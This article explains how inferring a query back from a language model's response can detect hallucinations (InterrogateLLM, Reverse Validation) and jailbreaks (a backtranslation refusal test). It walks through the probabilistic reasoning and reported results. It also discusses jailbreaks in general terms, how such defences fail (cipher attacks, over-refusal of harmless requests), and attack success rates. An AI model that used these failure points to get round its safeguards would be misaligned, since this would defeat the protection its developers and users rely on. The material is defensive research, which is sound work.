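# Checking language model answers backwards: detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks by inferring the query from the response

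## What does it mean to check a model's answer backwards?

Checking a language model's answer backwards means inferring from the answer what question or instruction could have led to it, then using that inference to decide whether to trust the answer. Researchers use such checks to catch invented facts and harmful requests that a user has disguised.

### Queries, responses and what can go wrong

The query (Q) is the text a user enters, such as a question or an instruction, and the response (A) is the text the model returns. The model generates the response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same query can produce different responses.

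A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, give the standard formula, in which token i with score zᵢ gets the probability

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and T is the temperature. Take two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first gets about 73% of the probability and the second 27%. At T = 0.2 the first gets more than 99%. A temperature of 0 means, in practice, that the model always takes the top token.

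A hallucination is a fluent but false or unfounded statement by a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) opens with an example in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked the same question three times. It gave three different wrong dates, "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", even though it had been told to answer only if it knew.

Not every hallucination changes from one answer to the next like this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary. Their example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

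Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer one anyway. As a harmless example, a model that hosts a film quiz might be trained not to give away answers. It would refuse the question "Which actors played in *Casablanca*?", but a contestant could reword the request until the model listed the cast. Real jailbreaks work the same way but are used to get dangerous material.

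### The backward step and its three uses

The backward step infers a query from a response, producing the reconstructed query (Q′). The simplest way to do this is to prompt an ordinary model. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) ask a model to guess the request that a given response answers, with "Create a cake recipe" as an example of the format. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) also tried prompting, and built a reverse-trained model, which learns from scratch to predict text from the last token to the first, so answers come before their questions in its training text.

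Many queries can lead to the same response, so neither route exactly reverses the original computation. The backward step returns a likely query.

The next step depends on the purpose of the check. A match test, such as InterrogateLLM, compares Q′ with Q and flags a problem if they differ too much. Another approach gathers alternative queries, for which the same response would also be a likely answer, and compares the original query with them. A refusal test, the basis of the defence by Wang and colleagues, gives the model Q′ and flags a problem if the model refuses it.

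Suppose a user asks which actors played in the film *Casablanca*, and the model lists Humphrey Bogart, Mary Astor and Gladys George. Those actors were in *The Maltese Falcon*, another Bogart film, so a backward step will probably produce "Which actors played in *The Maltese Falcon*?" The two questions name different films, so the match test correctly flags the answer without anyone looking up a cast list.

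If the response is "Humphrey Bogart, Peter Lorre and Sydney Greenstreet", every name is correct. But the same three men also appeared together in *The Maltese Falcon* and *Passage to Marseille*, so the backward step could infer a query about any of the three films, and two of those queries would cause a false alarm in the match test. Alternative queries help because a check that lists all three films can distinguish a response that fits the original query and two others from one that doesn't fit the original at all.

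The refusal test doesn't check whether the names are right. An ordinary model would answer a question about a film's cast, so both the true and the false response pass. In the film quiz, the contestant's prompt was devious, but the backward step uses only the cast list and produces the plain question. The quiz model refuses that question, so the system withholds the list. It would do so even if the reconstruction named the wrong film, because the model refuses that question too. The refusal test can therefore work with a less accurate reconstruction than the match test needs, provided that the model would refuse the reconstructed question.

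### What "implies" means

It is natural to describe all this by saying that the response "implies" the query. In logic, one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A question is neither true nor false, so nothing can entail it in that sense. Here "implies" means "makes likely": the probability of the query given the response, p(Q|A), is high. Bayes' theorem connects this with the forward direction:

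p(Q|A) = p(A|Q) · p(Q) / p(A)

The term p(A) is the sum of p(A|Q) · p(Q) over every query that could have produced the response, so the formula already includes the alternative queries.

For example, suppose 60% of users who ask about the three films ask about *Casablanca*, 30% about *The Maltese Falcon* and 10% about *Passage to Marseille*. Suppose also that the model answers 10%, 30% and 20% of those queries, respectively, with exactly the names Bogart, Lorre and Greenstreet. Out of 100 users, 6 get this response after asking about *Casablanca*, 9 after asking about *The Maltese Falcon* and 2 after asking about *Passage to Marseille*. A user who got this response is therefore more likely to have asked about *The Maltese Falcon* (9/17, or 53%) than about *Casablanca* (6/17, or 35%), even though the response is true of *Casablanca*.

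### Where the idea came from

People were checking machine output backwards long before chatbots. Users of free online translation services would translate a text into a foreign language and back again, then judge the service by the result. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested this method on five such services and found it nearly useless. The correlation between the quality of the outward and round-trip translations was −0.04 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap.

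Two of his reasons apply directly to language models. First, when a round trip goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the forward or the backward translation failed. Second, a bad translation can still be turned back into the original text. One service translated "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into "tit for tat". Older systems resorted to word-for-word translation, which is easy to reverse. Similarly, if a language model's response begins "The cast of *Casablanca* was", the query is easy to infer whatever names follow.

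Later work partly restored the case for round-trip translation as a quality check. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, replaced word overlap with the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used this method to rank 22 English–German systems and compared the scores with human judgments. When commercial services translated the text back, the correlation was about 0.94 to 0.95, against 0.78 to 0.85 for word overlap. With the weakest back-translation system, it was still 0.91, against 0.51 for word overlap. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) also reports that the method works for neural translation, and attributes the earlier failures to copying by older statistical systems. InterrogateLLM also uses the embedding comparison.

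The term "back-translation" has a separate history in machine translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, translated target-language text back into the source language to make extra training pairs rather than to check any output. This improved English–German translation by roughly 3 BLEU points.

A closer ancestor of the backward score comes from research on dialogue. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, wanted to stop models from replying "I don't know" to almost everything. Asked "How old are you?", their model ranked that reply first and "Twenty-five" far below it. They trained a second model with messages and replies swapped, and used it to rerank the candidate replies by

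(1 − λ) log p(A|Q) + λ log p(Q|A)

where λ sets the weight of the backward term. The formula derives from mutual information, a measure of how much two things reveal about each other. "I don't know" fits any question and so points to none, which gives it a poor backward score. On Twitter conversations, the number of distinct word pairs as a share of all generated words rose from 0.107 to 0.270. The score rewards specific replies, though, and "I don't know" may well be the honest one.

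Backward checking has been used to detect hallucinations since 2023. Yerram and colleagues credit Yang and others, who that year generated questions from a model's answer and consulted external databases to find invented content. InterrogateLLM, introduced in 2024, works without the databases, and the refusal test appeared the same year.

### How researchers score a detector

Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict. The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that such a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated responses scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a hallucinated response with a sound one, and the hallucinated one scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector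 gets 1.

To act on the number, someone has to choose a threshold. If 10 of 100 responses are hallucinated, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time, so plain accuracy is a poor guide. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad cases and the share of good cases that the detector classifies correctly, which gives that detector (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%. A detector that catches 8 of the 10 hallucinations and passes 81 of the 90 sound responses gets (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%.

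The false alarm rate is the share of good responses, or of harmless requests, that a check flags. For the second detector it is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Even at that rate, 9 of its 17 alarms are false, because good responses are much more common than bad ones. In a jailbreak defence, a false alarm can make the system refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal.

Jailbreaks are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. If 12 of 50 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 24% and the defence success rate is 76%. Both rates depend on who decides what counts as harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 10 and counted an attack as successful only if the response scored 10. A lower cut-off could only have raised the attack success rate.

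### Checks that run forwards

Backward checks compete with methods that never reconstruct a query. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) generated a main response to a query at temperature 0 and 20 more responses to the same query at temperature 1, then measured how far those 20 supported each sentence of the main response. They reasoned that facts the model has learned will recur across samples, while invented ones will vary.

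Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, also samples several responses, but groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. With ten samples, the entropy is 0 if they all agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. For long texts, the method includes a backward step in which a model splits the text into single claims and writes questions that each claim might answer. The method then samples answers to those questions.

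Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023 and earlier. On the newer GPT-5.4, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 for the standard version, depending on the dataset. A large part of the problem is that all samples shared one meaning in 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, again depending on the dataset, so the entropy was zero.

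The other common check is to tell a model what to look for and ask it to judge the response. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) finds that such judges are a viable alternative to human evaluators for basic quality and security checks. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the general-purpose model GPT-6-sol on five types of hallucination and measured balanced accuracies from 77% to 83%.

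Their results also show that judges with the same overall score can make different kinds of errors. On claims that conflict with a supplied source or lack support in it, GPT-6-sol and a much cheaper judge from Perplexity, which returns only a verdict and its probability, both scored about 82.7%. The cheaper judge missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound responses. GPT-6-sol missed only 5.9% of the hallucinations but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound responses.

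## Why would checking backwards reveal a false answer or a hidden harmful request?

Checking backwards for hallucinations assumes that a false answer is often a good answer to some other question. A model that gets the capital of Australia wrong, for example, will probably say "Sydney" rather than "Oslo", and "Sydney" is the right answer to plenty of other questions. Yehuda and colleagues reason similarly that when a response drifts from the correct answer, the queries a model infers from it will tend to drift from the original query. Bayes' rule shows when this should happen.

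### From the response back to the query

There are two ways to work out how often a query Q and a response A occur together. One starts with the query: users enter Q with probability p(Q), and the model then returns A with probability p(A|Q). The other starts with the response: A turns up with probability p(A), and the query behind it was Q with probability p(Q|A). Both routes must give the same number, so

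p(Q|A) · p(A) = p(A|Q) · p(Q)

Dividing by p(A), and writing it out as a sum over all queries q, gives Bayes' theorem in full:

p(Q|A) = p(A|Q) · p(Q) / Σ p(A|q) · p(q)

The forward probability, p(A|Q), is what a model computes as it generates a response. The prior, p(Q), is how common the query is before anyone looks at the response. The denominator is a sum that includes the alternative queries, and each one that makes A likely increases the sum and lowers p(Q|A). The sum is very large for a reply such as "I don't know", so a backward score penalises generic responses, as Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEDOM*.

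In practice the backward step only estimates p(Q|A), and the estimate includes the backward model's own idea of what people usually ask.

### An example with three queries

Suppose users ask a model only three questions, all equally often: what the capital of Australia is, what its largest city is, and which city hosted the 2000 Olympics. The forward probabilities in this table are invented, and the backward ones follow from Bayes' rule.

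| Query | Chance that the model answers "Sydney" | Chance that this query was behind "Sydney" | Chance that the model answers "Canberra" | Chance that this query was behind "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Largest city | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2000 Olympics host | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The three priors are equal, so they cancel. Given the answer "Sydney", the probability that the query asked for the capital is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.95 + 0.95) = 0.14. Given "Canberra", it is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97. So when a user asks for the capital, the false answer scores much lower than the true one.

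The forward probability of "Canberra" was already a little over twice that of "Sydney" (0.7 against 0.3). Its backward score is about seven times as high. The gap widens because "Sydney" fits the other two queries better than it fits the capital query.

### When the check is certain to work

Yerram and colleagues prove that a backward score can remove every false answer in a simplified setting, where questions and answers are strings of tokens and each question has a set of true answers. The forward model's only fault is that it can confuse a question with any other that differs from it in one token, and so return a true answer to the wrong question. The backward model can likewise mistake an answer for another that differs in one token. The researchers multiply the forward probability by a positive power of the backward score, so an answer is ruled out if either is zero.

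Hollywood filmed *The Maltese Falcon* in 1931 and again in 1941. If the year is one token, the question "What actors played in the 1941 movie *The Maltese Falcon*?" and the same question about 1931 differ by one token, which makes them neighbours. A forward model might answer the 1941 question with the 1931 cast, led by Bebe Daniels and Ricardo Cortez. The backward model could connect that cast list with the 1941 question only if some true answer to the 1941 question differed from the list by at most one token. None does, so the backward score is zero and the false answer is rejected. The proof requires neighbouring questions to have answers that are more than one token apart, as they are here.

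The Australian queries don't meet this condition. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are one token each, they differ in only one token, and the backward model can mistake one for the other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover one-word answers, which are common in factual questions. Yerram and colleagues say their assumptions are stylised and may not hold in practice. Yin and colleagues also prove that a backward score penalises hallucinations, but their proof assumes that the query is harder to recover from a hallucinated response than from a correct one.

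### True answers that look false

"Sydney" is the correct answer to the largest-city query, but the probability of inferring that query from it is only 0.43, so a check that flags scores below 0.5 would reject it. A threshold of 0.3 would classify every answer in the example correctly, but only because the example has three queries. Suppose the example had five more queries with "Sydney" as the correct answer, such as which city has the Opera House, and the model answered each correctly with probability 0.95. The score for the largest-city query would then fall to 0.95 / 6.95 = 0.14, the same as the false answer's earlier score. Yehuda and colleagues list this many-to-one problem first among the limitations of InterrogateLLM.

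The prior can even make a false answer score higher than a true one. Suppose 80% of users ask for the capital, 10% for the largest city and 10% for the Olympic host. Given the answer "Sydney", the probability is now 0.56 for the capital query, where the answer is false, and 0.22 for the largest-city query, where it is true, because people ask about capitals more often. A backward step that has learned to strongly favor popular questions will have the same weakness.

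One way to avoid both difficulties is to ignore the priors and compare the original query with its best competitor. "Sydney" is 0.3 / 0.95 = 0.32 times as likely under the capital query as under the largest-city query. If the user asked for the largest city instead, the best competitor is the Olympics query, and the ratio is 1. "Canberra" is 70 times as likely under the capital query as under either of the others. Adding more "Sydney" queries of this kind, or changing how popular each query is, doesn't change these ratios. However, this method requires finding the competitors. A measure called inverse entropy is one attempt to use them.

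The length of the response matters too. Yin and colleagues use a standard identity from information theory, in which H stands for entropy, the measure of uncertainty behind semantic entropy:

H(A|Q) − H(Q|A) = H(A) − H(Q)

When short questions get long answers, responses usually vary more than queries do. The right-hand side is then positive, which means the query is easier to predict from the response than the response is from the query. With one-word answers, the response can be easier to predict. In the Australian example, with all other answers grouped together, the uncertainty is 0.78 going backwards and only 0.35 going forwards. Long responses should therefore suit the backward step better, but they are also more likely to repeat the question.

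### False answers that look true

A false answer can still score well, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Suppose a worse model answers the capital query with "Melbourne" 20% of the time, and gives that answer to each of the other two queries 1% of the time. Given the answer "Melbourne", the probability of the capital query is then 0.2 / 0.22 = 0.91. This is almost as high as the score for "Canberra", even though "Melbourne" is wrong, because the model rarely gives that answer to the other queries.

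Yehuda and colleagues found that a model that had produced a hallucination sometimes also reconstructed the original query from it, which they call "hallucinating back and forth". They compare their method with repeated police interviews, in which liars tend to contradict themselves, but acknowledge that some people can repeat a false story consistently. The problem became less severe when they used several models for the backward step, which fits the explanation because different models are less likely to share a false association.

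Half-true answers also caused trouble. When a model listed the full cast of a film and added one actor who wasn't in it, InterrogateLLM still recovered the right film and missed the error. Bayes' rule makes this almost inevitable. Suppose nine correct names each favour the right film over another by 10 to 1, and one invented name favours the other film by 10 to 1. If the names count as independent evidence, the odds are still 100 million to 1 for the right film.

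A good backward score is therefore evidence that the response fits the query, not that it is true. Forward checks have a similar limitation. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, and found that their scores separated stable answers from prompt-dependent ones much more clearly than right answers from wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that a detector without outside knowledge can measure only a model's confidence or consistency. None of the four was a backward check, but the explanation applies to any backward check that consults no outside source. Such a check adds a different test of consistency, and sometimes a second model.

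### Why jailbreaks need a different test

A jailbroken response usually gives the user what they asked for, even if they asked in a roundabout way. The response may fit the prompt perfectly, in which case the match test won't flag it. The test might flag the response if the prompt was heavily disguised, but it might also flag the response to a harmless request with an elaborate framing, such as a weather forecast in the voice of a pirate.

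Detecting a jailbreak depends on the refusal test. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers can write whatever prompt they like but have much less control over the response, because the model writes it. A successful attack must produce the material the attacker wants, and that material reveals the attack's purpose. The protected model then only has to refuse a plainly worded harmful request, which its training prepared it to do.

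Bayes' rule suggests why the inferred request should be worded plainly. Suppose a particular disguised prompt fits the response a thousand times better than the plain request does, but the plain request is a million times more common. The plain request is then still a thousand times more likely. The prior helps here, although it caused trouble with "Sydney".

If p(A|Q) in the formula describes the protected model, a plain harmful request would almost never produce the response, because the model would refuse it. Inverting that model exactly would therefore rule out the query that the refusal test needs. The test can still work because the backward step estimates which request the text would normally answer, rather than which request this model would have answered.

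The same tension affects a safeguard in the method of Wang and colleagues. A bad reconstruction can make the system refuse a harmless request, so they check whether the reconstructed query Q′ fits the response. They take the first N tokens of the response and compute the average log-probability that the protected model gives them after Q′:

l = (1/N) Σ log p(Aᵢ | Q′, A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁)

If l falls below a threshold, Wang and colleagues discard Q′ and release the response. A correct reconstruction of a harmful request could fail this filter because the opening words of a helpful response are unlikely after a request that the model would refuse. But the rest of the response is likely once those words are in place, so averaging over all the tokens probably keeps l above the threshold. For example, if the first of 50 tokens has a log-probability of −15 and the others have −0.5 each, the average is −0.79,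 well above the threshold of −2 that they chose. When they ran one automated attack against the model Vicuna-13B, this threshold left the defence success rate at 94%, the same as without the filter. A stricter threshold of −1 reduced it to 90%.

Yerram and colleagues use a variant in which a separate safety filter, rather than the protected model, judges the reconstructed queries. They generate several queries from each response and block the response if the filter rejects more than a set number of them. The reasoning is the same, since a filter that misses a disguised request may detect the plain version.

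Neither variant helps if the plain version of the request isn't blocked either. Wang and colleagues say their defence may not work on a model without safety training. They say it may also fail against attacks that use ciphers, because the backward step may not recover the request.

### Four possible outcomes

A system could run the match test and the refusal test on the same response, which gives four possible outcomes.

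| Outcome | What it suggests | Errors it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Match, and the model accepts Q′ | The response fits an acceptable request | Misses a false answer that leads back to its own query, and a harmful request that the model accepts even in plain words |
| Mismatch, and the model accepts Q′ | The response may be a hallucination | Flags a true answer that fits many queries; mistakes a jailbreak for a hallucination if the model accepts the plain request |
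| Match, and the model refuses Q′ | The request is borderline, or a small change of wording got it past the model | Blocks a harmless request because the model refuses one wording of it and accepts another |
| Mismatch, and the model refuses Q′ | The prompt may have hidden a harmful request | Blocks a harmless request when the backward step produces a harmful query by mistake |

Combining the two tests is harder than it looks in the table, because they need different reconstructions of the query. The match test needs the most likely query, but for the refusal test, Wang and colleagues tell the backward model to give the most harmful request if several are possible. For example, an article on how burglars get past window locks could answer a homeowner's question or a burglar's, and the instruction favours the burglar's. That is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but if the match test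 used the same query, it would flag a good response to the homeowner, and the refusal test might block the response too. A system that used both tests would probably have to run the backward step separately for each.

A response can also fail in both ways at once. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that a jailbroken model may hallucinate its answer. Evaluators who count such answers as successful attacks will overestimate the danger. The refusal test would tend to block these responses anyway, because it doesn't check whether they are true.

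### Do the two failures share a cause?

A common cause would give us more reason to expect one check to catch both hallucinations and jailbreaks. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* that the two do share a cause. They describe a jailbreak as a change to the input that minimises −log p(A*|input), where A* is a harmful target response, and a hallucination as a change that misdirects attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives to each input token. The loss minimised for a hallucination falls as attention concentrates on a chosen token, and a parameter λ controls how much the attention on all other tokens counts.

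Jin and colleagues prove that the two losses approach the same limit, and that the main parts of their gradients (the directions in which each loss changes fastest) align. These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The proof about limits assumes that the model already assigns nearly all its probability to the target response and nearly all its attention to the target token. The main term of each loss is the negative logarithm of the target's share, so it shrinks as that share approaches 1, whatever made the share rise. The proof about limits also requires λ to approach zero, while the one about gradients requires a large λ.

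They tested the theory on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two older models that accept images as well as text. On 50 commonsense questions, with image input switched off, the gradients of the two losses had a cosine similarity above 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. But they had chosen the targets in advance, so they were comparing two ways of deliberately steering a model towards a bad output. Hallucinations that arise without such steering could still have other causes.

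In their experiments, jailbreak defences also helped against hallucinations. On HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, LLaVA-1.5 answered 19.6% of the questions correctly. Two jailbreak defences, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, raised this by 12.8 points to 32.4% and by 10.6 points to 30.2%, respectively. OPERA, a method designed to reduce hallucinations, raised it by 23.2 points. VCD, another method against hallucinations, also helped against jailbreaks. It reduced the success rate of one attack on MiniGPT-4 from 74.8% to 25.2%, close to the 23.6% that AdaShield-Static achieved.

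These results are compatible with a common cause, but the gains from the jailbreak defences have a simpler explanation. Both defences add instructions to the prompt, and instructions that make a model more careful could reduce both kinds of failure even if the causes were unrelated. Testing a neutral instruction to take care would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but Jin and colleagues didn't include one.

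None of the four methods tested in the study infers a query from a response, so the study is not evidence about backward checks. No published study appears to have tested the same backward check on both hallucinations and jailbreaks. Yerram and colleagues come closest. They tested their reverse-trained model against jailbreaks, but for hallucinations they offer only the theorem about neighbouring questions.

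## How well does rebuilding the query expose invented facts?

InterrogateLLM uses the simplest form of the match test and reconstructs several queries from each response. It usually beat SelfCheckGPT in its first tests, but much of its lead came from using extra models.

### How InterrogateLLM works

The method needs a few-shot prompt, a list of example queries and answers that shows a model what kind of response to give. For film casts, the examples pair questions such as "What actors played in the 1995 movie *Jumanji*?" with lists of names.

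1. The forward model receives the examples in the order q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, followed by the user's query Q, and returns a response A.
2. The program swaps the order within each pair, giving a₁, q₁, …, aₙ, qₙ, and puts A at the end. A model that continues this text will write a query next.
3. One or more backward models each do this K times. Three models with K = 5 produce 15 reconstructed queries.
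4. An embedding model turns Q and each reconstructed query Q′ into vectors u and v. The program computes their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).
5. The program averages the similarities and raises an alarm if the average is below 0.91.

According to one sentence in the paper, the method flags a response when its score is above the threshold, but the accompanying algorithm flags it when the score is below the threshold, which is the only version that makes sense.

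The backward model's temperature rises from one attempt to the next. For attempt i, counting from 0, it is

Tᵢ = T₀ + i · (1 − T₀) / K

With a starting value of 0.6 and K = 5, the temperatures are 0.60, 0.68, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.92. Yehuda and colleagues raised the temperature in steps because some backward models return the same query every time. If the reconstructions still agree with the original query when sampling is more random, the response probably indicates that query strongly.

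Suppose five reconstructions of a question about *Casablanca* have similarities to the original of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.85. The last is lower because it names *The Maltese Falcon* instead. The average is 0.95 and the response passes. If three of the five named the wrong film, the average would be about 0.90 and the response would fail. Questions about two different films share most of their words, so even a wrong reconstruction can score fairly high, and a small change in the threshold can matter a lot.

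The researchers chose the threshold that best separated pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning from other pairs, so the method needs no labelled hallucinations. The reversed examples help the backward model a lot by showing both the kind of query, a request for a film's cast, and its wording. The model only has to infer the film's title and year. In an open conversation, it would also have to guess the kind of question.

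### Results on films, books and capitals

Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 films, 3,000 books and 181 countries. They asked GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama-2, all long since superseded, for a film's cast, a book's author and year of publication, or a country's capital. The table gives the AUROC for the film and book tasks, with K = 5 and rising temperatures.

| Task | Model that answered | Responses hallucinated | Same model works backwards | All three models work backwards | SelfCheckGPT |
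|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | GPT-3 | 37% | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| Films | Llama-2 7B | 87% | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Films | Llama-2 13B | 72% | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Books | GPT-3 | 38% | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Books | Llama-2 7B | 66% | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Books | Llama-2 13B | 58% | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

The best result, an AUROC of 0.874 for Llama-2 7B on films, had a balanced accuracy of 0.813. On the same responses, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.820 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.634. The researchers noticed that when a model hallucinated, its further samples often contained the same mistake, so SelfCheckGPT measured them as consistent and did not flag the response.

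When Llama-2 7B had to check its own responses, however, InterrogateLLM was only 0.003 ahead of SelfCheckGPT on films and was behind on books. Most of its lead on Llama-2's responses came from the additional models, one of which was the stronger GPT-3. (SelfCheckGPT had some help from GPT-3 too, which judged whether the samples supported the response.)

It isn't clear whether the extra models helped because they differed from each other or because one was better. On films, GPT-3 alone scored 0.824 on Llama-2 7B's responses and all three models together scored 0.874, so variety seems to have helped. On books, GPT-3 alone scored 0.828 and the three together scored 0.822, so the better model was enough. When GPT-3 had written the responses, adding the two weaker models barely improved the score.

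Making more attempts also helped, but less. On films, with the temperature held constant, raising the number of attempts (K) from 1 to 5 increased Llama-2 7B's AUROC on its own responses from 0.798 to 0.830. One attempt by each of the three models gave a higher AUROC, 0.840, with only three queries in total. Raising the temperature across attempts made little difference. Averaged over all the pairings of forward and backward models, it increased the AUROC from 0.803 to 0.813 on films and from 0.752 to 0.756 on books, and lowered it slightly on capitals.

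The threshold of 0.91 seems to have been a little too strict. Using the highest similarity instead of the average lowered the AUROC on films from 0.813 to 0.782, meaning the score ranked responses less well, but it raised the balanced accuracy from 0.739 to 0.751. The highest similarity can't be lower than the average, so fewer responses fell below the threshold, and that more than made up for the poorer ranking. Anyone using the method on a new task would do well to reset the threshold.

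We can't learn much from the results on capitals about whether the backward step helps. InterrogateLLM's AUROC was above 0.95, but so was that of a baseline that only compared the embeddings of the query and the response. On films, the same baseline reached 0.709 to 0.770 with the embedding model that InterrogateLLM uses, so the backward step did help there.

The film figures also depend on how the researchers defined a hallucination. They divided the number of names that appear in both the response and the reference list by the number that appear in either, and counted anything under 80% as hallucinated. Their example answer for *Jumanji* has 26 names, so a response that gave ten of them and invented none would score 10/26, or 38%, and count as a hallucination. The 87% rate for Llama-2 7B therefore includes lists that were incomplete but had no invented names, and a detector had to flag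 those too to get a perfect score.

### Asking for the subject back

*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) introduces Reverse Validation, which tries to recover only the subject of the query from the response. The method takes a passage about a person, place or thing, removes the name, and turns the remaining information into a question. A model then answers the question, and the passage passes if the answer is the original name.

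For example, a passage might describe *Casablanca* as a 1942 film directed by Michael Curtiz and starring Humphrey Bogart and Ingrid Bergman. The question would be which film fits that description. If the passage gave a different director and cast, the model would probably name another film, or none.

Like InterrogateLLM, this method uses no outside source. It consults only the language model itself, which Yang and colleagues treat as a store of facts, although Yerram and colleagues describe the method as consulting external databases.

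One version has a model write an ordinary question whose answer is the missing name. The other has it list the passage's claims as numbered requirements, then asks for something that meets them and the percentage it meets. The passage passes this second version only if the name matches exactly and the percentage is above 90. A passage can therefore fail even when the model returns the right name, because the model may also point out that one of the requirements is wrong.

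To test the method, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called PHD (passage-level hallucination detection). They chose 300 subjects from Wikipedia, 100 from each of three bands based on the number of Google results, and had ChatGPT write a short encyclopedia article on each. Human annotators checked every claim and rejected 78 of the 300 passages, counting even a minor error as grounds for rejection.

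The version with numbered requirements did better. It caught 60 of the 78 false passages, a recall of 76.9%. It also flagged 65 of the 222 true ones, so 48.0% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Its balanced accuracy was 74%. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly whether each passage contained false information, it accepted all 300.

Yang and colleagues report that the method works well on obscure and moderately known subjects but struggles with famous ones. They base this on the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, which was 63.6 for obscure subjects and 41.9 for famous ones. But F1 rises when errors are common. Flagging every passage would have scored 57.1 on the obscure subjects and 24.6 on the famous ones, so the method improved on that by 6.5 points for obscure subjects and 17.3 for famous ones. Their precision and recall give the following counts.

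| Google results for the subject | False passages caught | True passages flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 34 of 40 | 33 of 60 | 65% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 17 of 24 | 12 of 76 | 78% |
| Over 1 million | 9 of 14 | 20 of 86 | 71% |

The check flagged more than half of the true passages about obscure subjects, though the groups are small. In those cases, ChatGPT had written something correct about the subject but then couldn't name it from its own description.

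Some false alarms occur because the model's answer doesn't exactly match the subject's name. When the subject was "Maximilian II Emanuel", the model replied "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", which refers to the same man. In another case, it gave "Jordan" when the subject was "History of Jordan". When Yang and colleagues let a model judge whether two names matched, precision improved but the check missed many more false passages.

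The method performs worse with a weak backward model. When Llama-2 7B replaced ChatGPT, the version with numbered requirements caught 90% of the false passages, but its precision was 34.7%, so it also flagged about 59% of the true ones.

### Facts that models can't recall in reverse

The way language models learn probably explains the trouble with obscure subjects. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that B is A. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a virtual reality work called *A Journey Through Time*, and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact. The paraphrases always put the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

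GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training text had put the description first, but almost never when the text had put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same set. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

The same gap appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Web pages about Cruise mention his mother, but few pages start with her.

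A match test depends on this kind of recall. If GPT-4 had answered the question about Cruise's mother with her name alone, the backward step would have had to recall Cruise from that name. Going by the figures for all the celebrities, such a test would have wrongly flagged about two in three correct answers.

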